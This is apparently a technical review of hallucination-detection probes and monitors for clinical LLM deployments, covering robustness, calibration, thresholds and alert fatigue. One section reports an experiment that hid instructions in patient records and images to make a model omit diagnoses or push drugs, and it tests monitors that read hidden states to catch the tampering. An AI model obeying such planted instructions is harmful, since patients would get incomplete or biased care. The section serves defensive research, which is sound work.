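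On simple unaltered statements, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as the altered text became less probable under the model, and Haller and colleagues report the rate of decline as a slope. For their non-linear probe on this model, the slope was −0.43 on simple statements and −1.76 on MMLU exam questions. Across models, the slope on simple statements ranged from −0.07 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so a larger model is not necessarily a safer choice. The slopes are useful only for comparison. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so they don't give expected losses of AUROC.

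The researchers acknowledge that some of these alterations would rarely appear in a hospital. But typos and translated text would appear there, and translation damaged the signal even though it did not make the text more unexpected. Negation did not harm the new probes, so the negation errors that Mishra's team found probably reflect a gap in the training set, which is another reason to include negated claims.

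In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined probes meant to catch all kinds of hallucination. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people had marked unsupported content. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. A logistic-regression probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.795 on the whole collection, but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task.

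The gap arises because the tasks have very different error rates. The model hallucinated in 86% of the data-to-prose answers, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-prose answer and nothing else scores 0.712 without checking any facts. When Dubanowska and colleagues moved the trained probe to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, its AUROC was 0.514. The more elaborate detectors were also close to chance, scoring at most 0.552.

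A hospital could easily make the same mistake by pooling its documents. Suppose half the claims in a test set come from discharge letters, where 80% are false, and half from guideline answers, where 20% are false. A classifier that only recognises the type of document would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the pooled claims and 0.50 within each type. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which used one model's hidden states to check answers written by others, shows a milder form of this effect, with an AUROC of 0.894 on pooled RAGTruth answers but 0.859 when averaged over the tasks.

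Mishra's and Dubanowska's teams both moved trained probes between datasets and found that a good score on one is a poor guide to performance on another. The findings on wording partly conflict. Mishra's team considers the signal largely robust to style, while Haller's team considers it dependent on surface form. This is partly because the two teams altered the text to different degrees. Patient prose is close to what models read in training, and a probe trained on it performs no worse. Clinical notes are much less familiar, and even a probe trained on notes does worse on them, as we would expect from Haller's findings. Mishra's finding therefore applies best to a patient-facing assistant, and Haller's to a monitor that reads clinical records.

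### What happens when other text comes first

A claim in a hospital document also has other statements around it, and these can change its score. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured this on the DrugBank claims described earlier, with 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used the three-way probe sAwMIL to find the claims that each model treats as true. They then put other statements in front of each claim, in the form "Given x, P", and scored the result with a probe trained on such conditional sentences:

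stability of P = (number of statements x after which P still scores above the threshold) / (number of statements x tried)

The statements x are all the others in the same dataset that the model does not treat as false. The threshold is the lowest "true" score among the claims the model treats as true. A claim that stays above the threshold after 710 of 1,000 such statements has a stability of 0.71. The median of the models' average stabilities was 0.71 for drug claims, 0.88 for city locations and 0.74 for word definitions. Several of the smallest models had markedly lower stability on drug claims than larger models from the same family.

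A claim's score accounts for only about 39% of the variation in stability among drug claims. Dies and colleagues also paired claims that had similar scores but different stability, then challenged the model's answer three times. The less stable claim moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models. Across all three subjects, though, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in that direction in only 11 of 36 tests. Stability might help a monitor pick out true-scoring claims that deserve a second look, but the evidence is too weak to base an alarm on stability.

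The gap between drug and city claims reflects the surrounding statements as well as the subject, because drug claims followed other drug claims and city claims followed other city claims. A second way of estimating the same quantity put most values close to 1.0. A stable claim can still be wrong, for instance if the model learned an outdated indication.

In an earlier study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether unfamiliar material is especially disruptive. They gave 21 models lists of 100 statements about either famous fictional things or newly invented ones, then asked about real facts and counted how often a model withdrew its correct judgment that a claim was true. For claims about cities, the median rate was 27% after the fictional statements and 51% to 53% after the invented ones. In 10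 of the 21 models, the withdrawn claims included biomedical ones that are true only with a qualifier, such as morphine for colic.

Probes seemed far steadier, with withdrawal rates below 4% for drug claims, but that experiment changed only the probe's training data. The researchers relabelled the invented statements as true and refitted the probe. They did not put those statements in front of the claims, so the hidden states of the test claims never changed. The low rate suggests that a probe can tolerate having some invented drugs mislabelled in its training data. It doesn't show that a probe would remain steady when a patient's message mentions a disease that does not exist.

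### A test plan for a hospital's own text

An exam writer or a rewriting model wrote every wrong answer in the exam study, so the hospital should also test the probe on errors its own model has made. The plan below covers single claims, and claims inside long answers need further checks.

1. Collect about 400 drug and treatment claims from the questions, notes and messages that the monitor will read. Mishra's team tested on 100 pairs, which left a margin of about ±0.06 on each AUROC, and four times as many would roughly halve it.
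2. Pair each true claim with a false one that differs by a word or two, and add a separate set of the model's real errors. Include true and false negated claims. If a language model does the rewriting, have a clinician check that the false claims are still false. Claude silently corrected wrong answers until its prompt included an example of leaving them wrong.
3. Write the same claims in textbook wording and in local wording, and compare the scores. Then leave out one specialty at a time during training and test on it.
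4. Fix the layer, the probe and the prompt before looking at the test results.
5. Run the cheap alternatives on the same claims: a word count, a text-only classifier, a rule based on document type, and the model's own probability of "yes".
6. Score the claims alone and again inside the documents they came from.
7. Report AUROC and calibration error separately for each type of document and each specialty, and refit the calibration for each type.

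If the probe fails on local text, the hospital may not need thousands of new labels. In *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined probes from five other datasets with one fitted to a few local questions, and used held-out local data to learn how much weight to give each. With 25 local questions, this raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.741 to 0.826. Adding two paraphrases of each question also helped. The datasets covered general knowledge, not medicine. The 25 questions also required 375 labelled answers, because each question had three wordings and each wording had five answers. Li and colleagues labelled these automatically against reference answers, but a hospital without reference answers would need a clinician to judge them.

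## Finding doubtful claims in free-text answers

In most of the tests so far, the probe was given a finished claim, such as an exam answer or a DrugBank sentence. A deployed model writes whole paragraphs, and one paragraph can contain a correct indication, a wrong dose and a sensible warning. A single score for the paragraph wouldn't show the clinician which part to check. The monitor therefore has to split the answer into claims, choose which tokens to read for each one, and combine dozens of token scores into a few useful ones.

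### One treatment answer, step by step

Suppose a doctor asks about a woman who has trouble sleeping, and the model writes: "Zolpidem is a reasonable choice for her insomnia. Start with 10 mg at bedtime. Tell her not to drink alcohol with it." The dose is double the 5 mg the US label recommends for a woman starting on the ordinary tablet.

Each sentence here makes one claim, although other sentences can make several. "Start with 10 mg at bedtime" doesn't name the drug or the patient, so nobody can check it on its own. A language model can rewrite it as "The recommended starting dose of ordinary zolpidem tablets for a woman is 10 mg", but the rewritten claim has different tokens from the answer.

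The monitor can score a rewritten claim in two ways. It can run the claim through the model as new text and read the hidden state at the last token. This suits a probe trained on short claims, but it needs an extra pass for every claim. The monitor can instead keep the hidden states the model computed while writing the answer and record which tokens each claim came from. This adds almost no computing time, and those hidden states can reflect what the doctor wrote about the patient, but the probe must be trained on running text.

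The table illustrates the second method with invented scores and treats each word as one token. Each score is the probe's estimate of the chance that the word is part of an error.

| Sentence | Two highest-scoring words | Last word | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolpidem is a reasonable choice for her insomnia | "Zolpidem" 0.20, "insomnia" 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Start with 10 mg at bedtime | "10" 0.70, "mg" 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
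| Tell her not to drink alcohol with it | "not" 0.30, "alcohol" 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the highest score flags the dose. The last word's score misses it because nothing is wrong with "bedtime", and the average misses it because the other words' low scores offset the high score for "10". However, using the highest score makes false alarms more likely in longer claims, which have more tokens that could exceed the threshold by chance.

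A builder who wants one score for the whole answer could take the highest claim score, 0.70, or compute the chance that at least one claim is wrong, which is 1 − 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.83. The second method assumes calibrated scores and independent errors. Neither is likely. A model with little information about a drug, for example, will tend to get several details wrong at once. Whole-answer scores also rise with length. If each correct claim has a 10% chance of a false alarm, an answer with three correct claims has a 27% chance of at least one false alarm, and an answer with twenty has an 88% chance. Showing each flag beside its claim is usually better.

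### Scoring findings in radiology reports

In *ReXTrust*, Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar (2024) scored the claims in chest X-ray reports written by MedVersa, a medical model that reads images. They first split each report into single-claim findings, so "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" became three findings. ReXTrust then passes the layer-16 hidden states of every token in a finding through a small attention module, which combines them into one risk score between 0 and 1.

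GPT-4o labeled the data by comparing each finding with the radiologist's report on the same X-ray. It counted a finding as hallucinated unless the report fully supported it. The researchers trained on 231 patients and tested on 58 others, who had 424 X-ray examinations. The AUROC was 0.8751 for all findings and 0.8963 for clinically significant ones, meaning those that would call for treatment or follow-up. GPT-4o also selected the significant findings, and it probably missed some, because a clinician who rechecked a sample judged 8 of the 30 findings that GPT-4o had placed in the less serious groups to be significant.

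The average is good, but performance is weak for some findings. Even among the findings with the most confident scores, F1 was 0.91 for pneumonia but only 0.62 for pneumothorax (a leak of air around the lung that can be an emergency) and 0.58 for tubes.

The attention module contributed little. A simpler version that scored each token separately and averaged the results reached an AUROC of 0.8683, so a builder could reasonably start with that version. Averaging probably does less harm here than in the zolpidem example because most findings are only a few words long.

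It is less clear what ReXTrust detects. The comparison methods did not include a classifier that uses only the words of the finding. If MedVersa falsely reports tubes more often than it falsely reports clear lungs, the wording alone would predict many of the labels. A correct finding that the radiologist left out of the report also counts as a hallucination, so the probe may partly learn what radiologists tend to mention.

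### Scoring names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, scored smaller units called entities, which are specific details such as names, dates and citations. Each entity has a fixed place in the text, so the probe can score it as the model writes, without waiting for the sentence to end.

The researchers had several open models write long answers full of specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two both counted as hallucinated, so the probe learns to flag details that a web search could not confirm as well as false ones. A person who relabelled 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them.

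An entity can be longer than the mistake in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong, and a probe that had to give every token a high score would be learning from misleading examples. The training therefore combines two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ w · ℓ(y, p) + ω Σ ℓ(y, highest p in the entity)

ℓ is the penalty from logistic regression, p is a token's score, and y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The first sum is over tokens, with a weight w of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere, and the second is over entities. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later only from the highest-scoring token in each entity. For the zolpidem dose, a high score on "10" would then be enough, without one on "mg".

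A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.873 on medical prompts from HealthBench, which the researchers kept out of training, and 0.867 on general prompts. The scores of the exam probes in the previous section fell far more on new data. The difference may be partly because the same labelling process produced both of Obeso's datasets.

Adding small trainable adapters (LoRA) to the model raised the medical score to 0.906. Adapters can also change what the model writes, although a penalty on such changes kept the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B almost the same with little loss of AUROC. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, which is an advantage if a hospital has already tested that model. In the medical answers, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities, the linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated ones and the probe with adapters caught 71%. Obeso and colleagues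 consider these detection rates insufficient for high-stakes use.

In their training experiments, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones. A label set of one-sentence DrugBank claims is therefore unlikely to be enough for a monitor that reads paragraphs. The number of long answers needed may be manageable, since three further models with adapters reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 after training on 2,000 long answers each.

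The probes also worked on text that other models had written, usually with a loss of 0.02 to 0.04. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) reports similar transfer using the hidden states of smaller open models, which is encouraging for a hospital whose main model is closed. The probes may transfer because the open model has learned the relevant facts, or because the probe has learned that certain kinds of detail, such as exact citations, are often wrong whoever writes them. In Obeso's tests, probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models. Both results fit the first explanation, but comparing the probes with a text-only classifier would test it more directly.

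Because the method focuses on entities, it can miss a large class of false drug claims. In "Zolpidem is indicated for angina", the drug and the disease are both real, and only the connection between them is false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not target such errors, although their labelling sometimes marked a whole phrase when it could not attribute an error to one entity. A builder who adopts the method should label each pairing of drug and disease, or of drug and dose, as its own unit.

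### Scoring each word of a discharge summary

In a summary of a patient's stay, one unsupported drug name can sit inside an otherwise accurate sentence. Xiao and colleagues, whose comparison of predictions with and without the hospital record came up earlier, score each token separately. For each token they compute

support = log(probability with the record) − log(probability without it)

Suppose the model gives "metoprolol" a probability of 0.40 with the record and 0.02 without it. The support is log 20, or about 3.0. If the next drug gets 0.03 both times, its support is 0, which means the record did not make that drug more likely.

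This is one of up to 454 measurements per token for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Others include the size of the hidden states, how much attention goes to the record, and the probabilities of neighbouring words, since unsupported words tend to occur together. A classifier built from decision trees then produces the score. The method needs two passes through the model for each summary, and it can check text from any writer because the model only has to read the summary, not write it.

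The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.891 on summaries written by doctors, using the medical model BioMistral-7B. Its average precision (roughly the share of flagged words that are truly unsupported, averaged over all thresholds) was 0.55, compared with about 0.07 for flagging at random. On summaries written by a language model, OpenBioLLM-8B gave a higher AUROC, 0.936, but an average precision of only 0.29. Unsupported words made up only 2% of those summaries, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. Both figures are uncertain because these 100 summaries contain only about 114 unsupported passages.

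### Plausible mistakes are harder to detect

Many probe studies use false statements that no capable model would write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states also reveal realistic errors. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on the same two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B, and got much the same results, with a best average accuracy of 83%.

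They then replaced the false statements with plausible ones. For each true statement, they tried every other value that fit the template and drew the false version from those to which the model assigned nearly as high a probability as the true one, or a higher one. They also dropped facts that the model seemed not to have learned. The best average accuracy fell to 77% for Llama and 65% for OPT. For statements about animals, Llama's best result fell from 79% to 63%.

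In the hardest test, the models wrote the statements themselves. Each model answered each trivia question ten times, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged 55% to 59%, depending on the model and layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is far below Obeso's results on long answers. Part of the gap may come from using older, mostly smaller models and from reading only the last token. The choice of questions probably matters more. In an ordinary long answer, details about obscure subjects are wrong more often, so a probe can do well by detecting that the model has little information about a subject. Servedio's team paired each question with both right and wrong answers about the same subject, so a probe could not use that signal to tell them apart.

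If this explanation is correct, a probe should be better at flagging an invented dose for a rarely used drug than at telling whether 5 mg or 10 mg is right for a common one. Servedio and colleagues used no medical questions, so developers should repeat the test with drug doses before relying on a probe to check them.

### Checks that need no hidden states

A hospital can also sample several answers and see whether they agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

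H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If six of ten answers give the starting dose as 10 mg, three as 5 mg and one as 7.5 mg, H is 0.90. If all ten agree, H is 0.

RadFlag applies the same idea to radiology reports by checking whether findings recur in reports sampled with different amounts of randomness. The table compares the AUROCs of these methods with those of classifiers trained on hidden states or, in Xiao's case, a mixture of internal signals.

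| Text checked | Repeated sampling | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Long medical answers, Llama-3.3-70B (Obeso and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.87 linear, 0.91 with adapters |
| Chest X-ray reports, MedVersa (Hardy and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Discharge summaries by doctors, BioMistral-7B (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Short trivia answers, Llama-3.1-8B (Obeso and colleagues) | 0.91 | 0.92 linear, 0.97 with adapters |

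The trained classifiers clearly did best on all three kinds of medical text, but they had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of the same task or a similar one, while sampling needs no labels. Xiao's team also had to adapt semantic entropy awkwardly, by asking the model to explain each existing sentence ten times. On short answers, sampling was almost as good as the linear probe, and asking the model directly did about as well as the probe on some exam questions. Han and colleagues found that their probes were only comparable to sampling methods on long text, so the size of the advantage seems to depend on the set-up.

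The difference in computation is more consistent. Ten samples take about ten times the computation of one answer, while Han and colleagues report that their probes needed up to 100 times less computation than sampling methods. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe took 1.6 to 6.7 milliseconds per answer, while Llama-2-7B took about 4.3 seconds to write one. Training can still require a lot of storage. Saving every layer's activations for up to 96 tokens took 25 megabytes per answer, or about 375 gigabytes for the 15,000 answers, so it makes sense to save only the layers under consideration.

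Sampling is best at catching errors that change from run to run. It would flag every question in Servedio's hardest test, including the half that the model answered correctly. It misses errors that the model repeats, which were common in the dosing study by Kousar and colleagues.

A second model can act as judge, which requires at least one more model call per answer. If the judge is a closed model, the hospital also has to send patient data to an outside company. The judge may catch errors that the first model makes consistently, provided it learned something different. The MedHallu tests showed that a judge is much weaker at checking medical answers without the relevant passage than with it. Supplying the passage makes the method a form of look-up.

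Look-up compares each claim with a drug label or guideline. For the zolpidem answer, software would extract the drug, the tablet type, the patient's sex and the dose, then find the matching line on the label. The label gives 5 mg for women, so the software flags the claim. But the extraction has to be right. If the software misses that the patient is a woman, it will accept 10 mg, because the label allows men to start on that dose.

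Open-ended look-up is slow and error-prone. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls. When they planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude with web search caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Querying a drug database should be faster and more accurate for doses and contraindications, but it will raise false alarms on accepted off-label uses unless the hospital adds guidelines, and it cannot settle claims that its reference material does not cover.

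The strongest reason to accept these drawbacks is that a model can be confidently wrong. Suppose the model learned mainly from text written before 2013, when the recommended dose of zolpidem for women was 10 mg. All ten samples then give 10 mg, so the semantic entropy is 0. The probe may give "10" a low risk score, because the hidden states resemble those for a correct dose. A judge model trained on the same old papers may also approve the answer. Checking the current label would reveal the error, because it gives 5 mg.

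### Translating hidden states into words

A probe returns a number, and a clinician cannot see what it is based on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that produces text instead. One model, the verbaliser, turns a hidden state into a short description, and a second model tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward readable or true descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

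In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used a released verbaliser to monitor Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model, on clinical tasks. They made the model leave out diagnoses or favour particular drugs by hiding instructions in patient records and medical images. A second language model then checked either the model's answer or the translated hidden states for signs of tampering. It never read the original input, so the hidden instructions could not mislead it too.

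When the tampering made the model leave out diagnoses from written records, the judge detected it from the hidden states in 98% of cases with one way of delivering the instruction and 90% with the other. From the answers, it detected 4% and 2%. Two doctors who read a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of these omissions. On untampered cases, the judge reading hidden states raised at most one false alarm in each set of 50 records or 19 images.

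The judge did worse when the tampering promoted particular drugs. Working from written records, it detected 78% of cases with one delivery method and 14% with the other, although the second method had changed the model's recommendation every time. On Llama-3.3-70B, it detected 12% of cases with the second method and wrongly flagged the same share of clean records. The judge's instructions described the types of tampering in the experiment, so these figures do not show how well it would detect a new type.

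The experiment did not test ordinary false claims, and there is reason to expect the method to work less well on them. The model processes a hidden instruction to leave out diagnoses, so the instruction can leave a trace in the hidden states. A model that omits a drug warning because it never learned the warning has no such trace. The verbaliser also starts as a copy of the model it describes, and its descriptions may draw on its own knowledge. If both learned the old zolpidem dose, the description may not indicate a problem.

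Danger signs in the hidden states also did not predict which unsafe requests the model would refuse. Hauke and colleagues gave Gemma 20 plainly unsafe clinical requests, of which it refused 14 and fulfilled six. Concern appeared in descriptions of its hidden states while it was still reading 11 of the 14 requests it refused, and none of 20 harmless ones. But the same concern appeared for the six unsafe requests it fulfilled.

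Translation takes far more compute than a probe because the verbaliser generates a description for every token in the answer. Translation also needs a verbaliser that matches the model. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma is based on Gemma 3, so the released verbaliser might work on it, but medical fine-tuning could disrupt the verbaliser, as it can a carried-over probe.

Anthropic, which developed the method, already uses similar tools in production but limits its reliance on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may catch less. Monitors that translate internal activity can help fill that gap, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They are also meant to detect misconduct that a model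 does not put into words, rather than unintentional errors such as a wrong drug dose.

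## Setting the alarm threshold and deciding what a flag does

A monitor flags a claim when the probe's score crosses a threshold. Moving the threshold trades missed errors against false alarms. The best available trade-off depends heavily on how rare false claims are, which AUROC doesn't reflect.

### One day of flags

Suppose a hospital's model makes 10,000 claims a day, of which 9,700 are true and 300 (3%) are false. If the builder sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 10% of the true claims, it will raise 970 false alarms a day. The 3% is an assumption, and each hospital would have to measure its own rate.

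A second assumption makes it easy to calculate how many errors the monitor catches: the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. The gap between the curves, d′, then follows from the AUROC. The threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations from the average true claim, because 10% of a bell curve lies beyond that point:

d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

share of false claims caught = Φ(d′ − 1.28)

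Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. For an AUROC of 0.775, the average that Mishra and colleagues measured on textbook-style questions, d′ is 1.07. The monitor catches Φ(−0.21), or about 42%, of the 300 false claims, which is 125 claims. With the 970 false alarms, it raises 1,095 flags, of which about 11% mark false claims.

The table also includes a probe with an AUROC of 0.56, about what the same probes scored on an unfamiliar exam. It also adds two ways to catch 80% of the errors.

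| Probe and threshold | False alarms | Errors caught | Flags that are right | Unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.775, flags 10% of true claims | 970 | 125 | 11% | 2.0% |
| AUROC 0.56, flags 10% of true claims | 970 | 43 | 4% | 2.9% |
| AUROC 0.93, flags 10% of true claims | 970 | 240 | 20% | 0.7% |
| AUROC 0.775, catches 80% of false claims | 3,980 | 240 | 6% | 1.0% |

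Flags placed at random would be right 3% of the time, so the probe in the second row is almost useless. The excellent probe in the third row is still wrong in four flags out of five. If each flag takes two minutes to check, checking the flags from the probe in the first row takes 36.5 hours a day, or about 17 minutes for each error found. On a harder task, where 20% of claims were false, about half of that probe's flags would be right.

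The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. If a miss does harm H and a false alarm costs C, flagging a claim is worthwhile when its chance of being false, p, satisfies

p > C / (C + H)

In the first row of the table, the least suspicious flagged claim has a 6.4% chance of being false. That threshold is right if missing a false claim is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a wrong dose of a blood thinner is surely worse than that, and missing a wrong approval date probably isn't, so a builder should set separate thresholds for different kinds of claim.

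Standard ways of choosing a threshold can hide this judgement. Mishra's team reported the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the share of errors caught minus the share of true claims flagged. On their test set, where half the answers were wrong, this method weights a miss and a false alarm equally. When 3% of claims are false, it weights a miss 32 times as heavily as a false alarm, and the first probe would raise about 2,900 false alarms a day.

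### What calibration can guarantee

The cost rule works only if p is a real probability, and raw probe scores estimate probabilities poorly. A calibration method corrects the scores using a separate set of labelled claims.

Platt scaling passes the score s through an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

The builder fits only a and b, so a few hundred claims may be enough. The fit makes the average predicted probability match the share of false claims in the calibration set. Individual probabilities are right only if the true relationship between score and probability is S-shaped, which it is when the scores of true claims and the scores of false claims follow bell curves of equal width.

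Isotonic regression instead fits a step function. It assumes only that the chance of error never falls as the score becomes more suspicious, and it sets each step to the share of false claims observed there. It can fit shapes that Platt scaling can't when there is plenty of data, but with little data, a step may be based on four claims that all happened to be true, giving an estimated 0% chance of error.

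Neither method can correct a probe that ranks a wrong answer above the right one. On one statistics question, Llama-3-8B's probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 for being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which is less misleading, but the wrong answer still scored higher. Mishra and colleagues point to PING, which trains a probe for accuracy and calibration together, and cite a reduction in calibration error of up to 96% on one medical exam.

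The share of false claims in the calibration set also matters. Suppose half of those claims are false, and a calibrated probe gives a claim a 90% chance of being false, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 3% of claims are false in use, the builder has to multiply those odds by 0.03/0.97, which gives 0.28 to 1, or a 22% chance. Still displaying 90% would overstate the risk fourfold.

Conformal prediction, the method behind sAwMIL's abstentions, offers a firmer guarantee, but a 90% guarantee is easy to meet when only 3% of claims are false. A monitor that labelled every claim "true" would be correct 97% of the time and catch no errors. The builder should therefore calibrate on false claims separately. With 99 labelled false claims, for example, the builder can set the threshold at the twentieth-lowest risk score. A new false claim from the same source then has at least an 80% chance of reaching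 the threshold. This guarantees the share of errors caught but doesn't limit false alarms, which would number about 3,980 a day for the first probe.

All these guarantees assume that new claims resemble the calibration claims and that the model processes them in the same way. Clinical shorthand or a model update can shift the scores. Suppose an update moves every score half a standard deviation towards "false". The AUROC stays at 0.775, but false alarms rise from 970 to about 2,100 a day. If the scores move the other way, false alarms fall to about 360, which staff might welcome, but the number of errors caught also falls, from 125 to 71.

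### What happens to a flagged claim

The monitor can warn the reader, withhold the claim, look it up in a reference, or send it to a pharmacist.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Harm when the probe misses an error | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the reader | Reading time, and some correct advice rejected | The reader may take the lack of a warning as approval | Clinicians who can check the claim themselves |
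| Withhold the claim | A correct claim disappears, perhaps a safety warning | High, because readers may assume that someone has vetted the rest | Claims the reader can get elsewhere |
| Look it up | A fraction of a second of computing, if the reference is a database | The same as with no monitor, if the display doesn't imply that everything was checked | Doses, indications and interactions |
| Send it to a pharmacist | Minutes of skilled work, and a delay | The doctor may check less, expecting the pharmacist to | High-risk drugs, and flags that the look-up can't settle |

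Withholding flagged claims is hard to justify at the precision in the example, because the monitor would remove nearly eight correct claims for each false one. Some of those correct claims would be warnings, since the probes Mishra's team tested tended to reject correct statements containing a negation. If a monitor withholds a claim, the answer should show a gap so that it doesn't look complete.

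Looking up flagged claims first makes the other responses more practical. Suppose the look-up clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real errors, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. About 97 false alarms and 112 real errors would remain from the first probe's 1,095 flags, so more than half of those left would be correct. One pharmacist could check them in seven hours, whereas checking all 1,095 would take about five pharmacists a full shift.

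If looking up a claim is quick, the hospital could look up every claim. This would catch 270 of the 300 errors, more than twice as many as the two-stage system, but it would also raise 970 false alarms. The probe is more useful for claims that need a slow search through guidelines, where checking every claim would take too long.

Involving a pharmacist doesn't guarantee that a doctor will change an order. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors needed a password from a pharmacist to override a drug interaction alert. They overrode 65.3% of alerts, even after hearing the reasons against combining the drugs. Some of those decisions may have been sound, since the alerts included drug pairs with only relative contraindications.

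False alarms can also mislead pharmacists. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists compare photographs of dispensed pills with reference images. Without AI help, the pharmacists accepted 94.6% of correctly filled prescriptions. When the AI wrongly advised rejection, they accepted 81.2%, or 86.2% if it also showed how uncertain its prediction was.

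The researchers also conclude that displaying uncertainty protects against wrong advice to approve a misfilled prescription, because pharmacists rejected 83.3% of these prescriptions with the display and 76.7% without it. That evidence is thin because each pharmacist had only two such cases. With 15 pharmacists in each group, the percentages correspond to 25 and 23 decisions out of 30.

### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

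Prescribing software has warned doctors about drug interactions for decades, and they dismiss most of the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found an override rate of 79.8%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found a rate of 90% across 16 studies.

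These override rates don't show how often doctors were wrong. In the first row of the example, a perfect clinician would dismiss 970 of the 1,095 flags, an override rate of 89%. A clinician who ignored every flag would have a rate of 100%, so the two would be hard to tell apart by rate alone. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged across studies from 43.9% to 88.8% for dose alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

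Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop engaging with alerts because too many are irrelevant. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined how to measure alert fatigue. They recommend measuring it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A hospital can do this only if someone judges a sample of responses soon after launch, before fatigue sets in.

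Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts affects how clinicians respond to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and reported less vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10. The nurses reported their own vigilance at a single point in time, so the alerts may not have caused the difference. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose software produced 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, close to the 89% share of false alarms in the example. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

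Clinicians may also ignore accurate alerts. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool uses GPT-4o prompted with local guidelines, not a probe. It reviews the record during each visit and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge.

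Penda had to adjust the thresholds during live use. Early versions raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that local clinicians could not realistically fill, so the team made that rule more lenient. The team also moved the checks earlier. At first they ran when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

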